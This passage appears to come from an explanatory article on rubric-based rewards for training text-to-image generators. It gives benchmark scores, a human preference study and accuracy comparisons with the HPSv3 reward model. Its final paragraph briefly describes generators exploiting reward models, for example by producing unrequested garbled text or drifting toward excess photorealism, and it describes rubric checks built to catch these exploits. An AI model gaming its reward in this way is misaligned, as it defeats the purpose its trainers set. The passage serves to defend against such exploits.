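| TIIF, short prompts | 65.3 | 68.8 | 71.6 |
| TIIF, long prompts | 62.7 | 64.3 | 67.9 |
| UniGenBench++, short prompts | 61.0 | 58.8 | 62.7 |
| UniGenBench++, long prompts | 64.0 | 62.6 | 66.9 |

In a separate comparison, 30 people chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. They chose the image from the generator trained with AutoRubric-T2I 44.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

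The rules predicted choices less accurately than HPSv3 on HPSv3's own test data (63.9% against 74.0%), but more accurately on a benchmark from other sources (62.5% against 59.4%). The second result may matter more for training, because a generator soon produces images unlike those in any preference dataset. Scoring each image requires a VLM judgement for every rule.

Designers can also write rules against exploits they have already seen. Some reward models encourage garbled text that the prompt did not request, and *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a check for it. A VLM can detect such text from one image. Whether a generator has become too photorealistic is harder to judge that way, so for that second check the VLM also receives the starting model's image for the same prompt.
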